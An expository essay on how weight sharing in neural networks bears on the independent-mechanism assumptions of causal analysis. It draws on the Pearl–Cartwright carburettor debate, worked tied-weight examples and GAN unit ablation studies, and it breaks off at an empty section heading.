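# Shared weights and the assumption of independent mechanisms in causal analysis of neural networks

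## Mechanisms, interventions and the places where networks reuse weights

In causal analysis of a neural network, researchers try to explain what the network computes by changing something inside it and recording what else changes. They took their vocabulary from an older theory of cause and effect, which statisticians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists developed with drug trials and machines in mind. That theory usually treats a system as a collection of mechanisms that a person could alter one at a time. Most neural networks do not fit this description, by design, because they apply one set of weights (the numbers a network learns in training) in many places. For example, a network may apply one small filter at every spot in a picture, or one layer at every word of a text, so altering the filter or layer alters it everywhere at once.

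How much weight sharing harms a causal analysis depends on which assumption the analysis needs. "Independent mechanisms" can refer to at least three claims: that one can override a variable on its own, that one can change a mechanism on its own, and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. The first claim still holds when mechanisms share weights, but the other two fail.

### Equations and overrides

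A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each variable that the model explains. The equation gives the variable's value from the values of its direct causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) the example is a gas grill with three equations:

Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
Flame = Gas level × Igniter
Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

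The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the gas connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are each 0 or 1. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, all three variables on the left of the equations equal 3, which for the meat means well done. Each variable's mechanism is the function on the right of its equation, which computes the variable from its direct causes.

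To intervene on a variable is to set its value by some process from outside the model. For the flame, one could pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match. In the model, one replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and keeps the other two equations. The gas level stays at 3, because changing an effect does not change its cause, and the meat comes out rare. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this method, describes the operation as lifting a variable out of its old mechanism and placing it under a new one that fixes its value, while every other mechanism stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that Pearl's mechanisms are "autonomous" in the econometricians' sense, meaning that one can disrupt any of them without disrupting the rest.

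### Three meanings of "independent"

That encyclopedia entry also gives a smaller example, with letters in place of the numbers used here. Let Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X. The pair "Y = 2X, Z = X + 3Y" therefore has the same solutions as the pair "Y = 2X, Z = 7X", so passive observation could not tell the two pairs apart.

An override can distinguish the two pairs of equations. Suppose the first pair describes the real system, and we hold X at 1 and set Y to 0 from outside. Z drops to 1, whereas the equation Z = 7X would give 7. That equation fit every observation but failed when we overrode a different variable, Y. Mechanisms that are independent in even the weakest sense don't fail this way, because we can override one variable and the equations for all the others still hold. We will call this property separate override.

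We can also change a mechanism instead of a variable, for example by making Y respond more strongly to X, so that Y = 5X. The equation Z = X + 3Y still holds, and it implies that Z now equals 16X. In the other pair, we have to change the 7 to 16, because the 7 was 1 + 3 × 2 and so depended on the first equation's coefficient. Only the good pair has modularity, the property that one mechanism can change while the rest stay as they are.

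In *What Is a Mechanism?*, the philosopher Woodward (2002) makes modularity a condition on any acceptable model of a mechanism, meaning that it must be "possible in principle to change the behavior of one part independently of the others". His example is a block sliding down a ramp. Gravity pulls the block down the slope, and friction, which equals a coefficient times the force pressing the block against the ramp, holds it back. Greasing the ramp changes the coefficient but not the law for the gravitational pull. Moving the ramp to a weaker gravitational field reduces both the pull and the friction, since the block presses less hard, but the rule relating friction to that force stays the same. Woodward thought that mechanisms in mechanics and molecular biology often meet the condition. He was more doubtful about psychology, where box-and-arrow diagrams of the mind rarely come with evidence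 that one box can change alone.

Hausman and Woodward (1999) had brought the word "modularity" into this debate a little earlier, in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*. They used it to defend the causal Markov condition, which holds that once one knows a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects gives further information about it. Cartwright (2001), answering them and others with such views in *Modularity*, argues that there can be causation without modularity. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) points out that Hausman and Woodward state their principle in terms of "arrow-breaking" interventions, the kind that cut a variable off from its causes. The principle is roughly that when an intervention sets one variable, the equations for the others continue to hold. Taken literally, this is closer to separate override than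 to what Woodward wrote in 2002 about changing the behaviour of a part.

The gap understandably caused little concern. An override is itself the most drastic change of mechanism, since it replaces a function with a constant. Anyone who can override part of a grill or ramp can generally also change how that part responds to its causes. With shared weights, one ability no longer implies the other, so the term "modularity" is best reserved for Woodward's later, more demanding version, in which the altered part still responds to its causes, but differently.

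The remaining sense of independence concerns knowledge, and comes from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which Dominik Janzing, Jonas Peters and Bernhard Schölkopf developed for machine learning. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) says that the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that "do not inform or influence each other". The requirement that modules not influence each other is modularity again, but the requirement that they not inform each other is new, and means that knowing one mechanism should not help a person guess another. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) uses the example of altitude as a cause of temperature. Two countries may differ in how high their towns lie, and a table of those heights does not help anyone work out how air cools with altitude.

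The principle therefore combines several claims, and *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) also includes the claim that variables can be intervened on separately. Combining them is convenient when they all hold, but it is presumably also why readers treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

None of this means that the variables are statistically independent. Gas level and flame rise and fall together on any working grill. What should be independent, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) stresses, is the mechanisms considered as algorithmic objects, things that one could write down as a program. That suggests a test by compression: write each mechanism as a string of bits, then see whether compressing the strings together saves any space over compressing each by itself. If it does, they had something in common. *Causal versions of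 Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) calls the principle itself informal and credits the formal version to Janzing and Schölkopf in 2010 and to Lemeire and Janzing in 2012. For a cause X and an effect Y it requires, up to a constant, that

K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the distribution in question. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) notes that the right-hand side is never the smaller one, so any gap between the two sides measures redundancy. Nobody can compute K in general, and in practice people fall back on substitutes.

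The independence assumption is easier to apply to networks when it is stated in terms of parameters. In this version, each mechanism has its own parameter, θ₁ for one and θ₂ for another, and the two are drawn independently, so that p(θ₁, θ₂) = p(θ₁) p(θ₂). Learning θ₁ then doesn't change the probability distribution of θ₂. If each parameter can take 256 equally likely values, recording one takes 8 bits and recording both takes 16, so someone who knows θ₁ still needs 8 bits to specify θ₂.

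Tying the weights replaces the second draw with the equation θ₂ = θ₁. Recording both parameters now takes 8 bits, because once the first is recorded, the second can be described as identical to it. The two parameters share 8 bits of information, the most that two such parameters can share. By this measure, tied weights violate the assumption of independent mechanisms as much as possible, while two ramps from the same workshop might violate it only slightly.

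### A network as a causal model

A neural network fits the scheme of variables and equations unusually well. Its variables are activations, the intermediate values that it computes in the course of one run. The input comes from outside, like the setting of the gas knob. Every activation has an equation, and the weights settle which function that equation contains. Someone studying a natural system has to infer the equations from data, whereas someone with a network's code and weights can read them off. (Whether such equations, by the million, explain anything to a human being is another matter.)

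Experimenters can intervene on a network's activations or on its weights. In an activation intervention, they set or change an intermediate value during a run and leave the weights as they are. Two common forms are ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average, and activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a different run. In a weight intervention, they change the stored parameters, and every later run on every input uses the changed values.

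A causal model of a neural network does not usually include the weights as variables. They are treated like oxygen in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's grill example, where the flame depends on oxygen but the model leaves it out on the assumption that there is enough. One could make a shared weight a variable and draw an arrow from it to every activation that depends on it. The weight would then be a common cause of those activations, and changing it would count as an ordinary override. This is a good way to draw the model, but it doesn't make it any easier to change one place where the network applies the weight without changing the others.

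Several of the relevant networks are transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector of numbers for each place in the sequence, called a token position. A layer is one stage of the computation that revises these vectors. The residual stream is the running vector at a position, to which each layer adds its output. Within a layer, attention brings information into the current position from other positions, in most language models only earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position using that vector alone.

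Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer of a typical language model does this at position t:

mₜ = xₜ + Attention(x₁, …, xₜ; A)
yₜ = mₜ + MLP(mₜ; B)

Here xₜ is the residual stream at position t as it enters the layer, and yₜ is the residual stream as it leaves. Each position has its own activations, but all positions share the weights A and B, which is why A and B have no subscript t.

### Four kinds of reuse

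A use is one application of shared weights. Networks reuse weights across image locations, token positions, repeated passes or time steps, and roles. Separate override remains possible in all of these cases because the run produces a separate activation at each use, and a program can overwrite one activation without changing the code or weights that produce the others. Modularity and informational independence fail in every case, though the failures differ somewhat.

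Sharing across image locations is the oldest and simplest case. A convolutional network slides a small filter over a picture and computes the same weighted sum at each position. A 3-by-3 filter that moves one pixel at a time over a 28-by-28 image has nine weights and covers 676 positions. Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, say that sharing reduces the number of parameters to store and train, and that applying the same operation everywhere helps a network recognise an object wherever it appears. Because the filter is the same everywhere, measuring it at one position also measures it at every other. An experimenter can set the filter's output at the top left corner to zero without changing the equations for the other 675 outputs, but altering one of the nine weights alters all 676 mechanisms.

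Ott and colleagues also built an alternative, the free convolutional network, which keeps a separate filter for each location. The nine weights of the example would become 6,084. Modularity holds in this network because one location's filter can be changed without changing the others. Yet when they trained such networks on randomly shifted images, the separate filters grew more alike, so that one could roughly predict a filter from its neighbours even though they shared no weights. A system can therefore be modular and still violate the requirement that one mechanism carry no information about another, and resemblance between two mechanisms is not evidence that they share storage.

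Their network learned separate filters from the start of training. An untied copy is more useful for analyzing the parts of an existing network. It has the same starting weights as the original but a separate set for each use.

As in the layer equations above, a layer's MLP uses the same weights B at every token position. Overwriting the MLP's output at the fifth token leaves its equation at the ninth unchanged. The *values* at the ninth may change in later layers, because attention there draws on the altered fifth position, but that is an ordinary causal effect. Editing B changes the equation at both tokens, and at every token of every text the model processes afterwards. The list of affected mechanisms is therefore open-ended, whereas it was limited for a picture of fixed size. Informational independence also fails completely here, because knowing B at one position means knowing it at every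 other.

When a network reuses weights across passes or time steps, the uses happen in sequence. A recurrent network applies the same weights at each time step, and a looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times. In both, hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ; w), with the same w for every k. Setting h₃ by hand leaves f unchanged, so the network still computes h₄ as f(h₃; w). Changing w alters every pass, so it does not isolate any one of them. The fourth pass then receives a different input, because the earlier passes have changed, and also applies a different function to that input. These two effects do not mix within a single convolutional layer, because the uses are parallel and their inputs do not depend on one another's outputs. Knowing the function that one pass computes reveals the function for every pass, but not the values they will produce.

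Sharing across roles differs from the other kinds of sharing because the mechanisms that share weights compute different functions. A language model has to turn each incoming token into a vector and, at the end, score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Some models use a single matrix E for both steps. To read token i, the network looks up row i of E. To score token i, it takes the dot product of row i with the final vector h. An edit to row i therefore changes both how the model reads the token and how likely it is to predict it, so modularity fails even though the two functions differ. Informational independence also fails, because once E is known from the reading step, describing the scoring step takes only a short instruction to compute dot products. But an experimenter can overwrite the vector looked up for a token in a particular run without changing E, and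 the scoring step will still use the original matrix.

### Where overriding and changing part company

In the example with Z = 7X, separate override and modularity failed together, which indicated that the equation was wrong. Woodward holds more generally that if changing one component automatically changes what we took to be another, we have probably divided the system wrongly. By that standard, the 676 stops of a convolutional filter would count as one component. Yet each stop has its own inputs and output, and its equation still holds when we override any of the others, so the division into 676 components passes the test that exposed the error in Z = 7X.

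His "in principle" allows some flexibility, since he requires only that separate change be possible given suitable interventions, not that anyone can carry them out in practice. A programmer can in fact carry them out by making an untied copy. But this adds storage that the original network does not have, so it seems more accurate to say that only the copy is modular.

A weight change is also a flawed substitute for an override. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out conditions, due to Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, for what counts as an intervention on X when testing whether X causes Y. One is that the intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial violates this condition if taking the pill improves patients' mood and the better mood cures them. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the MLP's output at the fifth token affects a model's answer, and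 edits B to change that output. The edit has the same defect as the trial, because it affects the answer through the fifth token and possibly through all the other tokens too.

The two kinds of intervention can still agree on a single run. Suppose the shared weights w receive x at the use in question. The experimenter can compute f(x; w′), the output that new weights w′ would produce there, and write it in by hand. Everything downstream then comes out as it would in an untied copy of the network with w′ at that use alone. The experimenter has to compute a new value for each input. Editing the shared weights themselves gives the same result only when w and w′ produce identical outputs at all the other uses, on the inputs those uses receive in the altered run.

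A network and its untied copy therefore behave identically on every input and under every activation override. They differ only once someone changes a weight, so an experimenter who only overrides activations cannot tell whether the weights are shared.

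## Two laws with one parameter: the carburettor dispute and a network worked by hand

Machines made of metal can share parts between mechanisms too. A long dispute in the philosophy of causation concerns one of them, the carburettor, which mixes petrol with air for a car's engine. Cartwright, in *Causation*, describes how it controls the amount of petrol in its chamber before ignition. Working from David Macaulay's book *The Way Things Work*, she arrives at four causal laws, which in slightly altered notation are:

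Petrol in chamber = f₁(airflow; α) × pumped petrol + α′ × petrol leaving the emulsion tube
Airflow = f₂(air pressure in chamber; β)
Petrol leaving the emulsion tube = f₃(petrol in the tube, air pressure in chamber; γ)
Air pressure in chamber = f₄(suck of the pistons, throttle setting; σ)

The Greek letters are coefficients that set how strongly each cause acts, and they all depend on the geometry of the chamber. To make airflow respond more to pressure, an engineer has to reshape the chamber, which also changes the other three laws. Cartwright concludes that "no one of these laws can be changed on its own", so modularity fails.

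She also gives the practical example of a mechanic who wants more acceleration from the pedal and widens the venturi, the passage through which the pistons suck air, to let more petrol through. This would probably backfire, because widening the passage also changes how far the air pressure drops, and low pressure is what sucks petrol out of the nozzle.

The sharing is deliberate. In a talk at the London School of Economics, Pearl had illustrated modularity with a circuit diagram in which each causal connection has its own physical mechanism. Cartwright answers that this would waste space and material in a carburettor, where much of the engineer's skill lies in getting one shape to do several jobs. Network designers share weights partly for similar economy, but a tied weight is a purer case of sharing than her chamber. She says that the geometry "partly" determines α, and her list allows for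 other influences on each coefficient. If one of those influences acted only on the first law's coefficients, an engineer could use it to change that law alone. Two uses of a tied weight can't be changed separately in this way, because both use the same stored number.

### Stopping one of two falling objects

Cartwright repeated the carburettor example in a book, and Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replied to it. Shutting down an equation, he says, need not involve its parameters at all. It means overruling the equation, which stays as it was but no longer controls the outcome variable. He illustrates this with two objects in free fall, whose accelerations are

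a₁ = g
a₂ = g

where g is the Earth's gravitational pull. Pearl grants that nobody can modify g in one equation without modifying it in the other. But a person can grab the first object and stop it. The first equation then becomes a₁ = 0, while the other object falls as before. Gravity still pulls on the object in the hand, and the hand supplies a force f that cancels it:

a₁ = g + f/m₁, with f = −g·m₁

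Pearl credits the economist Haavelmo (1943) with this way of representing an override, as an extra term that keeps the left-hand side constant. The same method works on the carburettor, where a flow regulator at the emulsion tube would fix how much petrol comes out without changing the chamber.

Pearl and Cartwright are both right, because they are answering different questions. Cartwright asks whether anyone can change a law so that an effect responds differently to its causes, while Pearl asks whether anyone can override a variable. Cartwright's definition of modularity obscures this difference. She offers two tests: one law can vary alone, or each variable has an outside influence that can vary separately from the others. But in her equations, varying a law means replacing it with a constant, which the flow regulator does. Her argument about the chamber is instead about coefficients, and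 it shows that modularity fails in Woodward's later sense, in which the altered part still responds to its causes.

With extra equipment, one can sometimes change a law on its own. If a light rope runs from the first falling object over a frictionless pulley to a counterweight with a third of its mass, the object accelerates downwards at g/2, while the second object still falls at g. This changes the first object's law and not just the value of its acceleration, which still depends on g. On the Moon the object would fall at half the lunar g, whereas an object held in a hand stays still in both places. The original system did not include the rope and pulley, much as a network lacks the storage that an untied copy of it needs.

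Pearl thinks his method applies even when no one can carry out an override. "Symbolic modularity does not assume physical modularity," he writes. He says that no legal or educational measure now available can stop people smoking, although it is possible to stop cigarette advertising. Scientists can still define the effect of smoking on cancer, and can often work it out from experiments they can run.

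Cartwright's worry, in a passage that Pearl quotes, is about planning. Someone who puts a policy in place seldom makes so precise a cut, and the policy may change a host of other things. Cartwright (2010), in *Reply To Steel And Pearl*, gives an economic version: substituting new values for a variable without changing a parameter θ is not what a government can do in the long run, according to Lucas. (Robert Lucas was an economist who argued that people change their behaviour in response to a policy, so coefficients estimated before the policy may not survive it.)

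A program can make the precise cut that Pearl's override requires, so the practical obstacle to it doesn't arise in a neural network. But someone who fine-tunes or edits a model is in much the same position as Cartwright's government, because the change affects every computation that uses the altered weights.

Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, respond to Cartwright's comments on their earlier argument for the causal Markov condition. They accept that her comments exposed gaps in the argument, and they reconstruct its central part. They also doubt her claim that the condition typically fails when a cause produces by-products by chance. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, calls their proof invalid. She adds that its real premise is that any relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal, not that people can use causes to manipulate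 effects. Chance by-products don't arise in a network that always computes the same output from the same input, but the Markov condition still bears on shared weights, as a small example helps to show.

### One weight, used twice

The smallest network with a tied weight has one number as its input, x, one as its middle activation, h, and one as its output, y:

h = w·x
y = w·h

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = w·w·x. With w = 2 and x = 1, h is 2 and y is 4. The first multiplication by w produces h, and the second produces y.

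Cartwright's point holds here, because raising w to 3 changes both equations and no value of w changes only one. Pearl's point also holds, because if an experimenter sets h to 3 directly, the equation for y is still y = 2h, so y is 6.

To find the effect of changing one use, we need the untied copy:

h = w₁·x
y = w₂·h

Both w₁ and w₂ start at 2. To find what y would have been if only the first use had had a weight of 3, we run the copy with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, which gives y = 6. The original network can never be in that state, but the question is still well defined because the starting weights, the list of uses and the edit together determine every number in the copy. The question is about the copy before any further training, which might move its two weights apart. The comparison would then mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the training.

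Here are the effects on y of two edits, starting from y = 4:

| | Weight raised from 2 to 3 | Weight set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First use alone | +2 | −4 |
| Second use alone | +2 | −4 |
| Sum of the two | +4 | −8 |
| Both uses, as in the tied network | +5 | −4 |
| Interaction term | +1 | +4 |

The interaction term is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate ones. To see where it comes from, let the edit add an amount d to the weight. The change in y is then

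(w + d)²·x − w²·x = w·d·x + w·d·x + d²·x

The first two terms on the right are the effects of changing each use alone. The last is the interaction, which exists because the second use multiplies the first use's output. The interaction is 1² = 1 when the weight is raised by 1, and (−2)² = 4 when the weight is lowered by 2.

The column for zero matters most for ablation. Zeroing either use alone reduces the output from 4 to 0. Both measurements are correct, but adding them wrongly gives a loss of 8 from an output of only 4.

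Subtraction goes wrong in the same way. Cartwright considers how to learn the strength of one causal route when the available cause also acts through others. In the linear systems she studies, one can measure the total effect and subtract the part that came through the other routes, so that part needn't be zero as long as it is known. But the tied network is not linear in w. The total effect of raising w is 5 and the effect of the second use alone is 2, so subtraction gives 3 for the first use, whereas the copy gave 2. Both numbers describe real comparisons, because changing the first use adds 2 when the second still has its old weight (y goes from 4 to 6) and 3 when the second already has the new one (y goes from 6 to 9).

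The output alone may also not show which uses of the weight have changed. An untied edit with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2 gives y = 6x, and so does a tied edit that sets w to √6, about 2.45. The two networks differ only in the intermediate value h, which is 3x in the first and about 2.45x in the second.

### Why the gradient predicts 4

The gradient is the rate at which a quantity changes as a weight changes. Training uses the gradient of a measure of error, but the output y will do for an example. In the untied copy the two gradients are

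∂y/∂w₁ = w₂·x = 2
∂y/∂w₂ = w₁·x = 2

In the tied network w₁ and w₂ both equal w, so when w rises by a small amount they both rise by the same amount. The chain rule therefore adds the two gradients:

dy/dw = ∂y/∂w₁ + ∂y/∂w₂ = 2 + 2 = 4

Differentiating w²·x directly gives 2·w·x, which is also 4. However many times a network uses a weight, the gradient with respect to that weight is the sum of its per-use gradients, each taken with all the uses at their current value.

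That last condition explains why the gradient predicts a rise of 4 when the true rise is 5. The gradient adds 2 for each use of the weight, but each 2 is correct only if the weight in the other use stays at 2, and changing w changes both. For small edits the error hardly matters, because the interaction d² shrinks faster than d. Raising w by 0.1 changes y by 0.41 against a prediction of 0.4, and raising it by 0.01 changes y by 0.0401 against 0.04. The error is much larger when w is set to 0, where the gradient predicts a fall of 8 when the true fall is 4.

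In this example, the gradient's prediction exactly equals the sum of the separate effects, because y is a straight-line function of w₁ when w₂ is fixed, and of w₂ when w₁ is fixed. Most networks contain curved functions, so changing even one use would have a different effect from the one its gradient predicts. The error of the overall prediction would then include that curvature as well as the interaction.

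Per-use gradients can also cancel. Take a different network in which the two uses are parallel, with y = w·a − w·b, and let both inputs a and b be 1. The per-use gradients are +1 and −1, and they sum to 0. On this input no change to w has any effect on y, yet raising the weight from 2 to 3 at the first use alone would raise y by 1. A weight edit that does nothing is therefore poor evidence that the individual uses do nothing. (There is no interaction in this case. Neither use feeds into the other, and the network only takes the difference of their outputs.)

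Tying also affects training. Suppose we increase y in the original example by moving each weight by 0.1 times its gradient. In the untied copy, both weights go from 2 to 2.2, and y becomes 4.84. In the tied network, the gradient is 4, so w goes to 2.4, and y becomes 5.76. The weight moves twice as far at each use in the tied network because the gradients from both uses are added.

### More than two uses

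For a network with K uses, let F(S) be the output of an untied copy that has the new weight at the uses in a set S and the old weight at all the rest. F(∅), where the set is empty, is the output of the original network. The interaction term for any set of two or more uses is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · F(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of uses in S. This is an inclusion-exclusion formula, which alternately adds and subtracts outputs until nothing remains except the part that requires all the uses in S to change together. Applied to one use, it gives the effect of changing that use alone. For two uses it becomes F({1,2}) − F({1}) − F({2}) + F(∅), which in the example is 9 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 1. The effect of the tied edit is the sum over all the non-empty sets:

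F(all uses) − F(∅) = Σ I(S), summed over every non-empty set S

Suppose the chain uses the weight a third time, so that y = w·w·w·x. With x = 1, raising w from 2 to 3 takes y from 8 to 27, a rise of 19. Changing w in only one use adds 4, so the three separate changes account for 12. The interactions within each of the three pairs add 2, for a total of 6, and the interaction among all three uses adds the remaining 1. Interactions therefore account for 7 of the 19, more than a third of the effect, compared with a fifth when there are two uses.

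Calculating every term takes 2^K runs, which is 8 for three uses and 4,096 for twelve. For the 676 positions of a convolutional filter, the number of runs has 204 digits. An experimenter might measure only single uses and pairs, but would then need a reason to think larger sets contribute little.

People often want one number per use, with the numbers adding up to the whole effect. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, gives such numbers by splitting each interaction term equally among the uses involved. When w rises to 3, each use gets its own effect of 2 plus half of the interaction term of 1, or 2.5, and the two shares add up to 5. When w falls to 0, each gets −4 plus half of 4, or −2. Changing the uses one at a time and averaging each use's effect over all orders gives the same figures. When w rises to 3, for example, a use adds 2 if it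 changes first and 3 if it changes second, for an average of 2.5.

The split is a fair way to divide the total change, but it doesn't describe an intervention. Changing the first use of the weight in the example to 3 raises y by 2 or by 3, depending on whether the second use has also been changed, and never by 2.5. The shares also depend on how the uses are grouped. In the three-use chain, each use gets a third of 19, about 6.33. If the last two uses are counted as one unit, the first use's share becomes 6.5, although the network hasn't changed. Every share is also calculated from the outputs of mixed networks, with the old weight in some places and the new one in others, which neither training nor a tied edit would produce.

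### A fixed value does not replace a function

With x = 1, setting h to 3 gave the same output as changing the first use to w₁ = 3, because 3 × 1 is 3. The match disappears on other inputs:

| Input x | Original y | y with h set to 3 | y with only w₁ = 3 | y with w = 3 at both uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

When x is 2, the untied edit raises y from 8 to 12, while the override lowers it to 6. The override lowers y because holding h at 3 means adding Haavelmo's extra term, 3 − 2x, to the usual value of 2x. That term is +1 when x is 1 but −1 when x is 2. The override disconnects h from the input, whereas the edit makes h respond more strongly to it, so the two produce the same output only when x is 1.

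A test on one input therefore can't show that an activation override can substitute for a weight edit. No single value of w₁ would reproduce the override on every input, because w₁ would have to be 3 when x is 1 and 1.5 when x is 2, and no value would work when x is 0.

An activation intervention can imitate the untied edit on every input if it applies a rule instead of a fixed value. Here, multiplying h by 1.5 on each run works, because 1.5 × 2x is 3x. Larger networks rarely allow such a simple rule. If W is a matrix that maps a long input vector to a shorter output, two inputs can produce the same output under W but different outputs under the new matrix W′. The experimenter then can't compute the right value from the old output alone and has to compute W′x from the input.

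### The weight as a variable

When the weight w is left out of the causal graph, the two-use network is a chain, x → h → y. Making w a variable adds two arrows, w → h and w → y. The equations for h and y don't change, but w now counts as one of the causes on their right-hand sides.

In this graph, raising w to 3 is a clean intervention on w, the common cause of h and y, and its effect on y is 5. The edit looked faulty earlier only because it was used as a substitute for an intervention on h, or on one use of w.

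We can separate the two routes on a given input without building an untied copy. If w rises to 3 but h stays at its old value of 2, y becomes 3 × 2 = 6. This increase of 2 comes through the direct arrow and equals the effect of changing only the second use of w. If w instead stays at 2 and h is set to 3, its value under the new weight, y is also 6, the same result as changing only the first use.

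The graph also shows that the question "What would y have been if h had been 3?" is ambiguous. If we override h, the answer is 6. If h was 3 because w was 3, the answer is 9. Cartwright discusses a system in which a common cause, v, fully controls two variables and nothing else can change either one separately. In such a system, she says, it is reasonable for some purposes to imagine changing one variable by changing v, which also changes the other. But this is the wrong reading for anyone who wants to know whether the first variable causes the second. In a network both answers are available, because we can override h separately as well as change it through the common cause, w. A researcher who wants to know what h does should use 6, and one who is planning a weight edit should use 9.

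The causal Markov condition gives a further reason to include the weight in the graph. Suppose someone collects runs from two versions of the network, one with w = 2 and the other with w = 3. In the plain chain, h is the only direct cause of y, so once we know h, x should not help us predict y. But h can be 6 because x is 3 and w is 2, which makes y equal to 12, or because x is 2 and w is 3, which makes y equal to 18. Knowing x therefore does help, and the condition fails. Adding w to the graph restores the condition, because h and w together determine y. If all runs come from one version, w is constant and the plain chain is enough. The condition that Hausman and Woodward defend is thus compatible with tied weights, provided the graph includes any weight that differs between runs.

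Cartwright might resist calling the weight a cause. In her toaster example, a lever moves the rack because someone has bolted the two together. She denies that the bolting is itself a cause of the rack's movement, since this would confuse the causes at work in the toaster with the reason those causal laws hold. A weight seems to be like the bolting, because it is the reason h responds to x as it does. But she also thinks that whether something counts as a cause depends on our purpose. A researcher tracing a single run can reasonably leave the weight out of the graph. Someone who edits weights, or compares versions of a model from different stages of training, is varying the reason the causal law holds, and for that purpose it seems right to give the weight a node.

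The untied copy fits into the same picture. Give each use a parameter variable of its own and add two equations:

w₁ = w
w₂ = w

The arrows now run from w to w₁ and w₂, and from those to h and y. The two new equations, w₁ = w and w₂ = w, represent the tying. An untied edit of the first use replaces w₁ = w with w₁ = 3 and leaves w₂ = w in place. This is the same operation as stopping one falling object by hand, applied to a parameter instead of an activation.

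## Image generators: changing one location or changing the rule

A group at MIT led by David Bau has intervened on convolutional image generators in both ways described so far. Between 2018 and 2020 it overrode activations, sometimes at a single location in a picture. In 2020 it also edited the weights of one layer, which changed how the generator drew one kind of object in every picture.

The networks were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator turns a vector of random numbers into a picture, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from real ones (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing*). The two networks improve by training against each other. The MIT group used two well-known generators, Progressive GAN and the later StyleGAN2. Progressive GAN's training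 starts with pictures of 4 by 4 pixels and adds layers that double the resolution. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation, so the results are for an older kind of generator.

### Forcing units off and on

A unit is the output of one filter at every location. The fourth layer of a Progressive GAN that generates images of churches has 512 units on an 8-by-8 grid, so each of the 64 locations has 512 activations. The finished image is 256 by 256 pixels, so each location corresponds to a patch of roughly 32 by 32 pixels.

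In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) first looked for units whose activations coincide with particular objects. They compared the area where a unit's activation exceeded a threshold with the area that a separate segmentation network labelled as, for example, a table. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by the two regions. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and shape. A high score shows only a correlation, so the group then intervened.

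Let r be the layer's activations, U a set of units and P a set of locations. Ablating the units means setting their activations at P to zero. Inserting them means setting those activations to a constant, based on the units' average where the object is present. All the other activations in r keep their values, and the later layers compute the picture as usual. The average causal effect of U on an object is

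E[object present at P after insertion] − E[object present at P after ablation],

averaged over random pictures and locations. It compares "on" with "off", and neither with the untouched picture. There are far too many sets of 20 units out of 512 to test each one, so the group gave every unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, tuned the strengths by gradient to increase the effect, and kept the 20 strongest.

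In pictures of conference rooms, ablating 20 units was enough to remove most people, curtains or windows, depending on which set of units was ablated. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as chairs in conference rooms, and the group suggests that the generator has learned which objects are essential to a scene. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ablated the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church pictures, which reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures.

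Walls and windows appeared where a tree had vanished. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had computed parts of the building that the tree then hid. That may be right, but the later layers could also have filled in a plausible wall once the tree units were off. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Some units produced visible flaws, and a person could find 20 such units in about ten minutes by looking at the pictures that activated each unit most. Bau and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance on pictures where these units were highly active. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and is lower when the generated pictures are more realistic. Ablating the 20 units lowered it from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired picture to the original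 72.4% of the time.

To insert doors, the group forced 20 door units on at one location at a time, covering every location in 10,000 church pictures. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and each door suited its building in size, orientation and style. It was nearly impossible to add a door in the sky or on a tree. *GAN Dissection* traces the effect of the same insertion through the later layers. The effect grew until the twelfth layer, and by the fourteenth it was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. How the later layers suppress the unwanted doors remained an open question.

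The later layers apply the same filters to walls and sky, so the forced activations pass through the same functions in both places. The generator therefore doesn't have one mechanism for walls and another for sky. The difference is in the surrounding activations, which are also inputs to those functions and which the experimenters left unchanged. The effect of inserting activations at one location therefore still depends on what the rest of the picture contains.

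### When an ablation is also a weight edit

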